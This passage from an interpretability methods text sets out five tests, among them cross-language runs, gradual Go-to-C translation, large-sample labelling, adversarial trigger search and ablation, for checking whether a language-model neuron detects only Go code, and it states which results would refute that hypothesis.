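1. Run the model on new Go files and on files in similar languages, such as C, Rust and Swift. This measures how much Go the neuron misses and whether it responds to Go or to code of that general type.
2. Translate Go functions into C one construct at a time, in varying order, while keeping the names and the task the same. This is about as close as text comes to rotating a curve. The activation should depend on how much Go syntax remains and not on what the program does.
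3. Collect 300,000 firings from separate documents in a broad corpus. A program labels them all, and people check every apparent exception, since some will be fragments of Go in forum posts or manuals.
4. Examine the strongest activations in text that should contain no Go, such as recipes, court rulings, system prompts and gibberish. Then search for new text with an objective that rewards activation and penalizes resemblance to Go. Before relying on the search, plant known second triggers in copies of the neuron, including arbitrary ones like number codes, and record how many it finds.
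5. Set the neuron to zero on Go code and on any exceptions, and measure how the predicted probabilities change on those tokens alone, so that a rare effect doesn't disappear in an average.

A single unrelated trigger, however rare, would refute the strict hypothesis if the neuron also exceeds the cut-off on newly written texts with the same trigger. The neuron would then be polysemantic, whether or not the last test showed that the model uses this second function. Isolated exceptions with no common pattern are harder to interpret and may be errors. If they made up clearly more than 1 in 100,000 firings in the random sample, they would refute the weaker claim that exceptions are rarer than that.

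If the neuron also fired on Rust, the hypothesis about Go would be false, although one about "Go or Rust" might be true. The researchers would then have to write down the new hypothesis and repeat the tests on text they hadn't yet used.
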